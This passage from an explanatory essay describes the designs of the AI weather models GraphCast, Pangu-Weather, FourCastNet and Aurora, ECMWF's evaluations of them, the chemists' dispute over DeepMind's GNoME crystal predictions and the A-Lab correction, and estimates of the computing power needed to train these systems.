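To build the mesh, Lam and colleagues started with an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces and 12 corners. They divided each triangle into four smaller ones, pushed the new corners out onto the surface of a sphere, and did this six times. After r rounds the number of points is

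10 × 4ʳ + 2

which gives 40,962 for r = 6. They also kept the links from every earlier round. The longest links, the edges of the original solid, span about 7,000 kilometres, and the shortest about 110.

The forecast begins with encoding. For each mesh point, a small network condenses the values from the surrounding grid points, about 25 on average, into a list of numbers describing the local weather.

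Next come 16 rounds of message passing. In simplified form, a link from point i to point j carries the message

mᵢⱼ = f(hᵢ, hⱼ, eᵢⱼ)

and point j then updates its own description:

new hⱼ = hⱼ + g(hⱼ, Σᵢ mᵢⱼ)

Here h is a point's description, e describes the link, and f and g are small networks that differ from round to round. Without the long links, 16 rounds would carry information less than 2,000 kilometres.

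Decoding reverses the first stage, as each grid point collects information from the mesh points near it. The output is the predicted change in the weather, Δ, which GraphCast adds to the latest snapshot:

X(t + 6 hours) = X(t) + Δ

Much of the atmosphere looks similar six hours later, so the network doesn't have to reproduce the whole map from nothing.

The new map then becomes the latest snapshot, and the process starts again. Forty repetitions make a ten-day forecast. Any error in one step feeds into the next, so Lam and colleagues gradually lengthened the forecasts on which they trained GraphCast, from one step to 12, or three days. This improved the longer forecasts but also made them blurrier.

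### Fourier methods and vision transformers

FourCastNet is a vision transformer in which a Fourier mixing step replaces attention. The step uses a Fourier transform F to rewrite the pattern across the patches of the map as a sum of waves of many lengths. A small network N adjusts the waves, a further operation S shrinks them all and removes the weakest, and the inverse transform turns the result back into a map:

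y = x + F⁻¹( S( N( F(x) ) ) )

Every wave extends over the whole map, so changing one affects all places at once. The technique is based on the Fourier neural operator, which university researchers developed to solve equations such as those of turbulent flow. Three of those researchers, who held posts at Caltech and Purdue, also co-wrote the FourCastNet paper. A separate network calculates rainfall from the other variables, because rainfall is zero in most places and very large in a few.

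Pangu-Weather adapts the Swin transformer, an image-recognition design that calculates attention only within small windows and shifts the windows in alternate layers so that information can spread. Bi and colleagues made two main changes. They added height as a third dimension, since many weather processes can't be described on a flat map, and they changed how the network handles position. Swin uses only the relative positions of patches, because an object in a photograph is the same object wherever it appears. Weather also depends on absolute position, so Pangu-Weather learns a separate adjustment for each band of latitude and height.

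To limit the errors that accumulate with each step, Huawei trained four networks, which step forward by 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and combined them to use as few steps as possible. A seven-day forecast takes seven steps, compared with 28 in a model that moves six hours at a time. A 23-hour forecast takes three six-hour steps, one three-hour step and two one-hour steps.

Aurora also has a three-dimensional Swin transformer, but Bodnar and colleagues wanted one model to accept many kinds of data, so they put an encoder in front of the transformer. The encoder, based on a general-purpose design called the Perceiver, condenses any number of atmospheric levels to three, and a matching decoder expands them again. They also left out Pangu-Weather's fixed adjustments for position, so Aurora can work at different resolutions. This flexibility was useful for the 0.1° version, because data that fine go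 back only to 2016. Training it first on the larger, coarser archives made it 25 per cent better on average than training it from scratch.

All these designs built on published work in image recognition, fluid simulation or applied mathematics. Huawei's transformer and DeepMind's graph network outperformed IFS within two months of each other, so the choice of architecture can hardly have been decisive. Their training data was much more similar, since both learned from about four decades of ERA5 at full resolution.

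### ECMWF's live tests

Meteorologists had good reasons to doubt the claims, because the papers were preprints by outsiders who had tested their models on past weather and mostly started them from ERA5. In early 2023 ECMWF became the first weather centre to run the models in real time. It started them from the same analysis it used for its own forecasts and put the results on its public charts.

Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues at ECMWF made the first systematic check in *The Rise of Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2023). They started Pangu-Weather from the operational analysis and compared it with IFS over the summer of 2022 and the following winter. Beyond three days ahead, its winter forecasts of Z500 and of temperature at about 1.5 kilometres were as accurate as those of IFS. Tests of surface temperature against European weather stations gave similar results, and Pangu-Weather was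 somewhat better at identifying unusually hot summer days. These favourable findings are more convincing because ECMWF produces IFS, the model Pangu-Weather competes with. Still, equal accuracy is a weaker result than the clear advantage Huawei had reported.

Both systems tended to fail on the same days. The daily errors in their six-day forecasts for Europe had a correlation of 0.54, and both forecasts for 6 February 2023 were badly wrong. The network, trained without the equations of physics, had much the same limits of predictability as the model built on them.

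#### The advantage of starting from ERA5

Part of the difference between Huawei's results and ECMWF's may come from the starting data. A live forecast that starts at noon can use observations made up to 3 p.m., since assimilation takes some time. ERA5's noon data also include observations made up to 9 p.m., so a model that uses them starts with some information about the weather it is supposed to predict.

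In *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, Bonavita (2023) estimated the benefit at about six hours, which makes a three-day forecast about as accurate as one for two and three-quarter days. Bi and colleagues, who had reported a lead of more than 12 hours over IFS, did not correct for this benefit. Keisler corrected for it by shifting the results six hours. Lam and colleagues started GraphCast at 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., when both kinds of analysis look ahead by the same three hours.

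The practical effect may be smaller than Bonavita's estimate, which comes from running IFS itself with the two assimilation window lengths. Rasp and colleagues scored Pangu-Weather and GraphCast forecasts started from ERA5 and from the operational analysis and found very similar results, although GraphCast's developers had first adapted it to the operational data. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues found that Pangu-Weather's forecasts for the first few days were more accurate when started from the operational analysis, which is newer and more detailed than ERA5.

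#### Smoothed forecasts

The other concern was blurring, which follows from the way the networks learn. Suppose a storm with winds of 20 metres per second is equally likely to hit a town or miss it, leaving the air calm. The expected squared error of a forecast f is

½ (20 − f)² + ½ f²

If the wind is equally likely to be 20 or 0, forecasting either value gives an expected squared error of 200. Forecasting 10 gives only 100, even though the wind will not be 10. Training on squared error therefore pushes a model toward such averages, and similar measures have a similar effect.

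Bonavita examined what this did to Pangu-Weather. Its forecasts contained too little detail at scales below about 500 to 700 kilometres, although its grid points are 28 kilometres apart. Vertical air movements, which are closely tied to rain, were only about half as strong as in IFS. Its winds and pressures also became less consistent with each other as the forecast went on. Bonavita concluded that the model was better understood as a tool for minimising certain forecast errors, and was not a general simulator of the atmosphere.

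Blurring doesn't account for all of the networks' lead. Lam and colleagues applied the most favourable amount of smoothing to both GraphCast and IFS, and GraphCast still did better on 88 per cent of targets. ECMWF similarly concluded that smoothing and the ERA5 start contributed to the gains but did not fully explain them. For rainfall, however, Rasp and colleagues used a score designed to discourage smooth forecasts, and IFS scored best.

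#### Weak storms

Tropical cyclones were affected most, because they have large differences in pressure and wind within a small area. Pangu-Weather located the storms of 2018 about as accurately as IFS did, but it underestimated their strength and missed smaller ones. Five days ahead, IFS forecasts included 86 of 107 observed cyclones, while Pangu-Weather's included 61.

Pangu-Weather underestimated the strength of Typhoon Doksuri, which struck the Philippines, Taiwan and China in July 2023. The lower the pressure at a storm's centre, the stronger the storm, and Doksuri's observed minimum was 944 hectopascals. IFS had forecast 957 more than five days earlier, while Pangu-Weather had forecast 986, a shallow depression rather than a major typhoon.

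Aurora's finer resolution seems to have helped with at least some storms. Aurora was the only one of four AI models to predict the sudden rise in maximum wind speed during Storm Ciarán, which hit north-west Europe in late 2023. That comparison covers a single storm, which Aurora's developers chose. In 2025 ECMWF still listed cyclone intensity as a weakness of data-driven models, including its own.

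### Dependence on the analysis

None of the four company models could turn raw observations into a forecast. Each needed a complete map of the present atmosphere, and in its live runs ECMWF supplied its own analysis, which IFS helps to produce. The companies had replaced the forecasting step and left the assimilation step to the weather centres. ECMWF estimates that the networks cut the energy used by the forecasting step about a thousandfold, but that figure excludes the energy used to produce the analysis and ERA5. According to Bonavita, ERA5 took far more computing to produce than any current operational forecast.

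The developers acknowledged that they relied on traditional weather research. Lam and colleagues wrote that their approach should not be seen as a replacement for traditional methods. Each of Aurora's adaptations took a small team four to eight weeks, while the competing physical models had typically taken years to develop. Bodnar and colleagues attribute that speed to the data available from decades of traditional research.

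The dependence may not be permanent. In 2024 ECMWF researchers built GraphDOP, a prototype that learns only from observations and predicts future observations without an intermediate analysis. Its forecasts were usable but, as of 2025, still less accurate than those of IFS.

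## GNoME and the dispute over its predicted materials

Researchers could compare AlphaFold 2's predictions with structures solved by experiment, and the weather models' forecasts with the weather. GNoME is harder to judge because most of its predictions describe crystals that nobody has made. The 2.2 million new crystals that Merchant and Cubuk (2023) announced on DeepMind's website, in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, were calculated structures. Chemists have since argued about how many are new, possible to make, or useful.

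### Stability and the convex hull

A crystal counts as stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by regrouping into other substances. Testing this starts with the formation energy, which is the energy of a compound minus that of its pure elements. Chemists usually state it per atom, in electronvolts (eV) or thousandths of an electronvolt (meV). A negative value means the compound is lower in energy than its elements, but it is still unstable if its atoms could reach a lower energy by forming other compounds.

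Suppose that elements A and B form a known compound, AB, with a formation energy of −0.60 eV per atom, and that someone proposes a new compound, A₃B, at −0.25. The four atoms of A₃B could instead separate into two atoms of pure A, at zero, and two atoms' worth of AB. The average would be

(2 × 0 + 2 × (−0.60)) / 4 = −0.30 eV per atom

The mixture is lower by 50 meV per atom, so A₃B should decompose. At −0.35 it would lie 50 meV below the mixture and count as stable. On a graph of formation energy against composition, the lines joining the lowest compounds form a boundary called the convex hull, and the test of stability is

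distance from hull = formation energy − energy of the hull at that composition

A new stable compound lowers the convex hull and can leave an older compound above it, so that the older one no longer counts as stable. GNoME's crystals did this to at least 5,000 materials listed as stable in public databases, and later discoveries may do the same to GNoME's crystals.

The distance from the hull is often a small difference between much larger numbers, so a network can predict formation energies well and still classify stability incorrectly. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions*, built a public test partly to address this mismatch.

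The energies come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of calculating how the electrons in a material behave. Nature's 2025 feature *AI is dreaming up millions of new materials. Are they any good?* reported that most academic laboratories can run DFT on a handful of compounds but not on millions. The Materials Project, a public database at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, offers free DFT results for roughly 200,000 crystals. DeepMind used it for its first training data, many of the starting crystals for its search, and the standard settings for new calculations. Before GNoME, experiments had supplied about 20,000 crystals that are stable according to DFT, and computer searches had raised the total to 48,000.

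### GNoME's search loop

Merchant and colleagues generated candidates in two ways. One was to swap elements in a known crystal for others, with the odds adjusted to favour unusual swaps. They also allowed partial swaps, which replace only some of an element's atoms. A partial swap, unlike a full one, can turn a crystal of the form A₂B₂O₆ into A₂BB′O₆, where a different element occupies half of the B positions. Full and partial swaps together produced more than a billion candidates, and 232,477 of the final stable crystals trace back to a partial swap. The other method started from a chemical formula alone. If a network rated the formula as promising, the team generated 100 random arrangements of its atoms.

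Ten separately trained graph neural networks estimated the energy of each candidate with a known arrangement. The team took the median and used the spread to measure uncertainty. Because a swapped crystal rarely has the right spacing between its atoms, the networks assessed each one at 20 different sizes, and the team kept the lowest energy. Candidates within 50 meV per atom of the estimated hull could go on to DFT, which let the atoms settle and calculated the energy more accurately. The team added the results to the training data, used the stable crystals as starting points for more swaps, and retrained the networks. The team ran this loop six times.

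| Measure | At the start | After six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate with a proposed structure | Under 6 per cent | Over 80 per cent |
| Hit rate from a formula alone | Under 3 per cent | 33 per cent |
| Average error in predicted energy | 21 meV per atom | 11 meV per atom |

The hit rate is the share of tested candidates that DFT confirmed as stable. Merchant and colleagues report that it was 1 per cent in earlier work. An 80 per cent hit rate means that the networks had become very good at predicting DFT's results, but it doesn't measure whether a chemist could make the crystals.

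Universities already had networks of this kind. Pandey, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting energy and stability of known and hypothetical crystals*, had trained one on about 27,500 DFT calculations. On the Materials Project data, DeepMind's improved design cut the best published error from 28 meV per atom to 21, and the rest of the improvement came with the data from the loop. The value of that data is clearest in the formula-only network, which gave no useful guidance when trained on the Materials Project and reached 33 per cent only after the team trained it on energies from their own random arrangements. DeepMind's position here differed from its position in biology or weather forecasting, because a company with enough computers could start with the public archive and then generate more training data for itself.

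The 2.2 million crystals all lay below the hull drawn from earlier databases. When the team redrew the hull to include them, about 381,000 remained on it, because many were less stable than other new crystals or mixtures of them. Between 2021 and 2023, other researchers had raised the number of known stable crystals from 35,000 to 48,000.

Merchant and colleagues checked the list in two ways. They recalculated some of the crystals with a more accurate form of DFT, and 84 per cent of those with two or three elements remained stable, compared with 90 per cent for the Materials Project. They also searched the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, which collects structures found by experiment. About 4,200 of its entries had the same composition as a GNoME crystal, and 736 also matched in structure, a figure the team considered a lower bound. Only 184 of the 736 had been discovered since the project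 began. The matches show that GNoME's predictions can be right, but other researchers made all 736 crystals without using them. The search also cannot give a failure rate, because the database does not record failed attempts to make a crystal.

### Novelty, order and usefulness

The best-known criticism came from Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two experimental chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, they reported "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.

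Their main objection was that GNoME predicted ordered structures for compounds that are likely to be disordered. One entry, TbSmSeO₂, has terbium and samarium atoms in separate, regularly repeating positions. The two metals have the same charge in this compound and are almost the same size, so in a real crystal they would almost certainly be scattered at random over the same positions. The material would then be a variant of a known lanthanum compound.

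DFT misses this because it calculates energies at absolute zero, while chemists make most such crystals in a furnace. At a temperature T, the quantity that decides stability is the free energy,

F = E − T × S

where E is the energy and S the entropy, which is larger for disordered arrangements. Mixing two metals at random in equal numbers adds k ln 2 of entropy for each metal atom, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 °C that is worth about 76 meV per metal atom. To survive, the ordered version must be lower in energy by roughly that amount, which is unlikely when the two metals are nearly interchangeable. GNoME's partial swaps may have added to the problem, since replacing half of a metal with a close relative creates exactly this sort of entry.

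The pattern extends well beyond a few examples. Giving similar metals separate positions makes a crystal less symmetrical, and about a third of the stable list falls into four symmetry classes that lack a centre of symmetry. Only one class of that kind is among the 24 most common for known crystals, and it accounts for about 1 per cent of them. Johannes Margraf, a computational chemist at the University of Bayreuth, trained a model on experimental structures to recognise likely disorder. Nature reported that it classed 80 to 84 per cent of GNoME's stable crystals as disordered in real life. That figure is also a machine-learning prediction, but it agrees with the symmetry statistics.

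Cheetham and Seshadri also drew ten entries at random from the stable list and found a known counterpart for each structure. Ten is a small sample, but if fewer than about three-quarters of the list had such counterparts, the chance of finding ten out of ten would be less than one in twenty. A known structure with a new combination of elements can be a real discovery, and they called one of the ten impressive.

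Cheetham and Seshadri also questioned how useful the predicted materials would be. More than 18,000 entries contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute quantities, and another 23,529 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. These entries make up about 11 per cent of the list. The proposed lithium conductors for batteries looked encouraging, but many contained ions that tend to break down at a battery's voltages. Cheetham and Seshadri still considered the underlying approach sound, and most of their suggestions were ways to filter the list using ordinary chemical knowledge.

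Critics also said that many of GNoME's supposedly novel crystals were duplicates. *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases*, a December 2025 article in the chemistry magazine C&EN, reported calls for the journal to retract the GNoME paper for this reason.

DeepMind first responded that it stood by "all claims" in the paper, according to Silicon Republic. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of its lead authors, who has since left to found a company, later accepted that many of the ordered structures would probably turn out to be disordered, and described GNoME as a signpost to compounds worth investigating. The paper had listed disorder and the difficulty of synthesis among its open problems. But it had also claimed an "order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity", and this was the claim that provoked the chemists.

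### The A-Lab dispute

On the day the GNoME paper appeared, *Nature* also published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), from Berkeley. It described A-Lab, in which robots mix powders, heat them and examine the products with X-rays. Software trained on published recipes chooses the ingredients and temperatures, and if a recipe fails, another program proposes a better one. The team reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days. Two DeepMind researchers were co-authors, but the targets came from the Materials Project, and DeepMind's data served as a cross-check on their stability. A-Lab therefore did not directly test GNoME's list, although it seemed to supply the missing experiments.

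The dispute turned on the X-ray evidence. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks, which researchers compare with the pattern calculated for the structure they expect. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through the products and concluded that none was new. Of the 36 that the team had classed as full successes, they found errors in 35:

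| Error | Number of the 36 products |
|---|---|
| Calculated pattern fits the data very poorly | 18 |
| Team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| No evidence for the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| Compound correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

Magnesium nickel oxide, Mg₃NiO₄, is a clear example. If its metal atoms were ordered, its X-ray pattern should have an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern had none. The team had reground the sample by hand and reheated it after the robots failed to make the compound. The result was probably a disordered mixture that chemists have studied for years. For a compound of lead, tin and antimony, X-rays could hardly have shown whether the metals were ordered, because tin and antimony differ by a single electron and scatter X-rays almost identically. Leeman and colleagues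 identified the product as a known relative of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the A-Lab work, replied in December 2023 that a person could analyse the samples better, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do (Chemistry World, 2024). He later argued that making a disordered version of a predicted compound normally counts as a success. That standard is reasonable for testing a recipe, but meeting it does not show that the product is a new material.

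The dispute ended with the researchers partly retreating from their claims. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) explained that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had mistakenly been included in the training data. After reanalysing the other 40 reported successes by hand, they confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive. The paper's title no longer includes the word "novel" and is now *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

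The corrected result, 36 of 57 targets, is still impressive as robotics, but it is also a reason for caution about lists like GNoME's. Szymanski and colleagues found no clear link between calculated stability and successful synthesis among these targets, all of which were on or very near the hull. Slow reactions caused 11 of the 17 failures, a problem that DFT energies alone do not reveal. In another case, the DFT calculation itself was probably wrong, since it places LaMnO₃, a compound that chemists make routinely, 120 meV per atom above the hull.

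### Syntheses and uses by 2026

In 2025 DeepMind's evidence of practical value was still modest. A spokesperson told *Nature* that other researchers had independently made more than 700 of the predicted compounds, essentially the matches in the original paper. The spokesperson also said that GNoME structures had helped guide the synthesis of several new caesium compounds, which might be of interest for optoelectronics and energy storage. These compounds are better evidence than the matches because the predictions came first and influenced what chemists made. In 2026 Kohli repeated the figure of 2.2 million new materials but acknowledged that laboratories must still make and test the most promising candidates.

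GNoME's calculations may prove more useful than its list of predicted materials. Merchant and colleagues used them to train a second model, which predicts the forces between atoms, and then used that model to simulate how ions move through 623 materials absent from its training data. Berkeley Lab has also added GNoME's stable crystals to the Materials Project, the public database that started the search. A-Lab has turned to the shortage of data on synthesis. *The Precursor Genome*, a 2026 preprint, presents an open record of 1,035 reactions that the lab's robots carried out.

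Predictions from other developers and public databases have similar problems. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, found that MatterGen, Microsoft's system for generating crystals with chosen properties, also fails to account for disorder, and reported that its showcase "new" compound had been in the training data. *From Database to Diffractometer*, a 2026 conference talk, described attempts to make compounds predicted by the Materials Project and two similar databases. When these attempts failed, competing disordered forms were often the cause.

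### A lead in calculation

AlphaFold 2 succeeded in a blind test at CASP, but GNoME has had no equivalent test. The comparison with other researchers' output of stable crystals relies on DFT, the same approximation that the networks were trained to reproduce, and it doesn't count failures to make the crystals, as a fair laboratory trial would. In a convincing trial, independent chemists would try to make every crystal in random samples of GNoME's list and a university's. Until someone runs such a trial, GNoME is much weaker evidence than AlphaFold 2 that a company had overtaken the specialists.

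DeepMind was clearly ahead in the number of calculations it ran. Its network was better than earlier ones, but universities also had access to the public data, the DFT method and the idea of using graph networks. Few of them could have paid for DFT on this scale. Much of what the critics found missing, such as the knowledge that zirconium and hafnium behave almost identically, required far less money and was common in materials departments.

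## How much computing power the systems needed

DeepMind's main advantage with GNoME was the number of calculations it could run. The same advantage might explain the other systems, since all four companies own or sell computing power on a huge scale. The papers contain enough detail to test this for every system except GNoME.

### The final training runs

*Estimation*, the guide to Epoch AI's public database of AI models, describes how the nonprofit research institute estimates training compute that developers have not published. Its staff prefer to calculate the number of operations from the network's design and the amount of data. When they can't, they multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. Utilisation is typically 30 to 50 per cent in large runs, because chips often sit idle until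 data arrives.

Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast for roughly four weeks, or 2.42 million seconds, on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips. Each chip has a peak speed of 275 trillion operations per second. With an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent, the estimate is

32 × (2.42 × 10⁶) × (275 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

The table uses the same method and utilisation for the other systems. The last column gives the cost of that much computing at the price Keisler paid in 2022, about $2.80 an hour for one NVIDIA A100 chip.

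| System | Chips | Training time | Estimated FLOP | Cost at Keisler's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler's model | 1 A100 | 5.5 days | 6 × 10¹⁹ | $370 |
| FourCastNet | 64 A100 | 16 hours | 5 × 10²⁰ | $3,000 |
| AlphaFold 2, one model | 64 TPU v3 (128 cores) | 11 days | 3 × 10²¹ | $19,000 |
| Aurora, first phase | 32 A100 | About 2.5 weeks | 6 × 10²¹ | $38,000 |
| GraphCast | 32 TPU v4 | About 4 weeks | 8.5 × 10²¹ | $53,000 |
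| Pangu-Weather | 192 V100 | About 16 days for each of four networks | 5 × 10²² | $320,000 |
| GNoME | Unpublished for the main networks | Unpublished | Unknown | Unknown |

The Pangu-Weather figure is the least certain. Bailie, Mukkavilli and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Graph Networks for Accurate Weather Forecasting via Lightweight Training*, put the training compute at nearly 3,000 V100-days. That is about 16 days on Huawei's 192 chips and probably covers only one of the four networks, so the table uses four times that amount. The estimate also assumes Huawei used the V100's fast 16-bit arithmetic. The chip's peak speed with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about an eighth as high, so if Huawei used that instead, the estimate would be about an eighth as large.

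The assumed utilisation of 40 per cent may be too high for all of these systems. Kurth and colleagues reached only 11.9 per cent of peak speed when they ran FourCastNet on 3,808 A100s. Efficiency usually falls as the number of chips rises, so the original run on 64 chips was probably more efficient. If GraphCast ran at 11.9 per cent, its total would be about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Errors of this size matter little here because the gap between these systems and general models is much larger.

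### Comparison with language models

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is the largest training run it knows of, and nearly 60,000 times the estimate for GraphCast. Epoch AI also estimates 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (which it labels low-precision) and 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (which it labels speculative).

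The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a fairer comparison is with a model from GraphCast's own time. OpenAI released GPT-4 three months after the GraphCast preprint. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 2,500 times as much as GraphCast and 400 times as much as Pangu-Weather.

The scientific systems also used far fewer chips. None of the scientific runs in the table above used more than 192, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 language model, on 16,384, according to Epoch AI. The leading machines in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) have more than 100,000 chips and cost billions of dollars. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how many such runs one site could complete in a month. At that rate, the site would need less than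 a minute to perform as many operations as GraphCast's training required.

The companies therefore did not need their largest computers for these final runs. A research grant could have paid for most of them.

### Experiments before the final run

A final run uses only the computing power needed by someone who already knows which design will work. The developers also needed computing power for small trials, failed versions and repeated runs, and none of the companies has published a total.

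Jumper and colleagues trained an initial AlphaFold 2 model to predict structures for extra training data, then trained five final models from different random starting points. If each took a full run, the six models together used about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP. They report in their paper that predicting the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids took 1.1 minutes on a V100. If that length were typical, predicting the 355,993 extra structures would have taken about 270 chip-days. With the settings used at CASP14, each prediction took more than eight times as long. The ablation experiments and the versions the team abandoned between the 2018 and 2020 contests required more training.

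There is no record of failed runs for GraphCast, but if the experiments used 20 times as much compute as the final run, the total would be about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or $1.1 million at Keisler's price. That is a lot for a university group to spend on one model, but not for a national weather service.

Experiments also take time. Running 20 four-week experiments one after another would occupy 32 chips for a year and a half. A company with hundreds of spare chips can try the same 20 ideas in a month and use the results to choose the next 20. The large computers probably gave the companies a bigger advantage in these experiments than in the final runs, but outsiders can't tell how much bigger without records of the experiments.

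### Public supercomputers and weather centres

FourCastNet is direct evidence that public institutions had suitable machines. Kurth and colleagues ran it on three supercomputers, two of them public: Perlmutter at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and JUWELS Booster in Germany. The third, Selene, belongs to NVIDIA. The 67-minute training run on JUWELS Booster used 3,072 A100s, 16 times as many chips as Huawei used for Pangu-Weather.

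Even at 11.9 per cent of peak speed, those 3,072 chips could perform GraphCast's 8.5 × 10²¹ operations in about 21 hours, and Pangu-Weather's 5 × 10²² in a little over five days. But spreading a modest training run over so many chips is difficult, and FourCastNet needed NVIDIA's engineers to do it. Scientists also have to share a national supercomputer with many other projects. A smaller allocation for a few weeks would have been more realistic and still sufficient.

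Weather centres used far more computing power than the neural networks required. Pathak and colleagues estimated that training FourCastNet took about as much energy as one ten-day forecast by ECMWF's physical model with 50 ensemble members. In a follow-up paper, Kurth and colleagues put a one-day forecast with 100 members at 2.71 × 10⁸ joules, so ten days with 50 members would take five times as much, or about 380 kilowatt-hours. Training FourCastNet would take a similar amount, about 410 kilowatt-hours, with 64 A100s drawing 400 watts each for 16 hours. By the same reckoning, the chips that trained all four Pangu-Weather networks used as much energy as about 230 of these ensembles. A centre that issues new forecasts every six hours runs that many within months.

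The weather centres' computers were different, however. ECMWF's ensemble needed more than 1,000 computing nodes, and its new machine in Bologna, which began operating in October 2022, mainly uses conventional processors, which are much less suited to neural networks than graphics chips such as the A100. According to Kurth and colleagues, the physical models were not ready for supercomputers designed around such chips, so a centre had little reason to buy many of them. It could still have rented them, and at Keisler's price GraphCast's final run would have cost about $53,000.

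### University groups

For a single university group, the answer depends much more on the system. Each node of Selene contains eight A100s, about as much hardware as a well-equipped group might have to itself. At 40 per cent utilisation, one such server would need

- 5 days for FourCastNet
- 5 weeks for one AlphaFold 2 model
- 10 weeks for Aurora's first phase
- 14 weeks for GraphCast
- 20 months for Pangu-Weather.

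A group could complete any of the first four systems, but at 14 weeks per attempt it could test only three or four full-size versions of GraphCast in a year. Many groups have less computing power than that. Bailie and colleagues, most of them at universities, trained their weather model on one A100 GPU and describe the cost of systems like Pangu-Weather as a significant barrier for many research groups.

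Memory was a separate limit. Pathak and colleagues calculated that the network Rasp and Thuerey had used on their coarse grid would need 83 gigabytes to process a single training example at ERA5's full resolution, more than an A100 has (40 or 80 gigabytes, depending on the version). FourCastNet needed about 10 gigabytes, because its Fourier mixing step uses less memory on large maps. Pathak and colleagues still restricted FourCastNet to 20 variables, partly because computing power and data were limited. They also estimated that training on 40 years of global data at a resolution of five kilometres, if such data existed, would take about two months on the hardware of the time.

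Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated since then. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. These companies rent out some of that capacity, as Google did to Keisler, so a university's access depends on its budget as well as the chips it owns.

### Larger biology models and cheaper weather models

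Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that the compute used to train models on protein and DNA sequences had increased eight- to tenfold a year over about six years. The largest model in the report was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein language model, which learns from protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the biotechnology company BioMap trained it on 768 A100s between January and June 2023. The run took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, 200 times the estimate for one AlphaFold 2 model and six times the level at which a US executive order, since revoked, required developers of biological models to report to the government.

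That growth seems to have slowed. Epoch AI later found that compute for the largest protein language models has grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021, while compute for the largest specialised models, a group that includes AlphaFold, has grown about 2.2-fold a year since 2022. The second figure is uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 7.4, and it rises to 4.3 when the analysis covers the top ten models instead of the top four. It is much clearer that the biggest protein language models use more compute than the biggest specialised ones, by a factor of about ten. In 2025, Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10²⁵ FLOP and found none, though it had already found 33 general models at or above that level, mostly language models.

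Some weather models now need much less computing power to train. Bailie and colleagues trained HiFlowCast on one A100 GPU in a single pass through the data, while comparable models normally need 100 to 200. On the same data, its average error was about 1 per cent lower than a GraphCast-type network's for forecasts one day ahead and 19 per cent lower for forecasts 13 days ahead.

These savings in computing power depended on two shortcuts. HiFlowCast reused parameters from already trained networks, so others had done part of the computation. It also worked on a grid of about 2,000 points, whereas the original GraphCast has more than a million. Bailie and colleagues showed that a small group can now test new designs with little computing power, but a full-resolution model on a single chip would be much harder. Keisler's 2022 model is in some ways more impressive, since it had 65,160 grid points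 and was trained from scratch.

### Where computing power was a barrier

GNoME is the clearest case, and most of its computing time went to DFT calculations rather than training neural networks. Merchant and colleagues mention "hundreds of millions of first-principles calculations", meaning DFT calculations, a count that probably includes each step in adjusting the positions of a crystal's atoms. They don't report the total computing time. Even at one minute each on a single processor core, which is optimistic for DFT, 200 million calculations would take about 380 years. Many of the calculations that started from random arrangements of atoms failed, which added to the computing time.

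The neural networks probably accounted for a small part of the computing power used. Ten networks were retrained over six rounds, making about 60 in all, but each was modest in size. Merchant and colleagues report training hardware only for their models of the forces between atoms, none of which used more than four chips.

Computing power limited DeepMind too. Merchant and colleagues assumed that the magnetic atoms in each crystal all point the same way, because testing other arrangements would have taken too much computing power at that scale. The more accurate form of DFT that they used for checks was on average five times slower. The limits must have been far tighter for university chemists.

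In protein research, however, academics could obtain as much computing power as it took to train an AlphaFold 2 model, at least through partnerships and public supercomputers. At about the same time as AlphaFold 2, a group led by the Technical University of Munich published the protein language models ProtBERT and ProtT5-XXL. Epoch AI puts both at 10²² FLOP or more, and each took at least three times the compute of one AlphaFold 2 model. Academics may still have lacked enough computing power in one place for a long series of experiments, since the computers available to DeepMind's rivals at CASP14 were divided among dozens of groups.

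In weather forecasting, a lack of computing power held back individual groups more than public institutions. Keisler came close to ECMWF's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the compute that GraphCast used. ECMWF could have afforded any of the final runs in the table, and probably many failed ones. But it had few people who knew how to make such a run work.

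## Teams, engineers and the organisation of the work

ECMWF didn't have enough people who could train large networks. This suggests another explanation, that the companies came first because of who they employed and how those people worked together.

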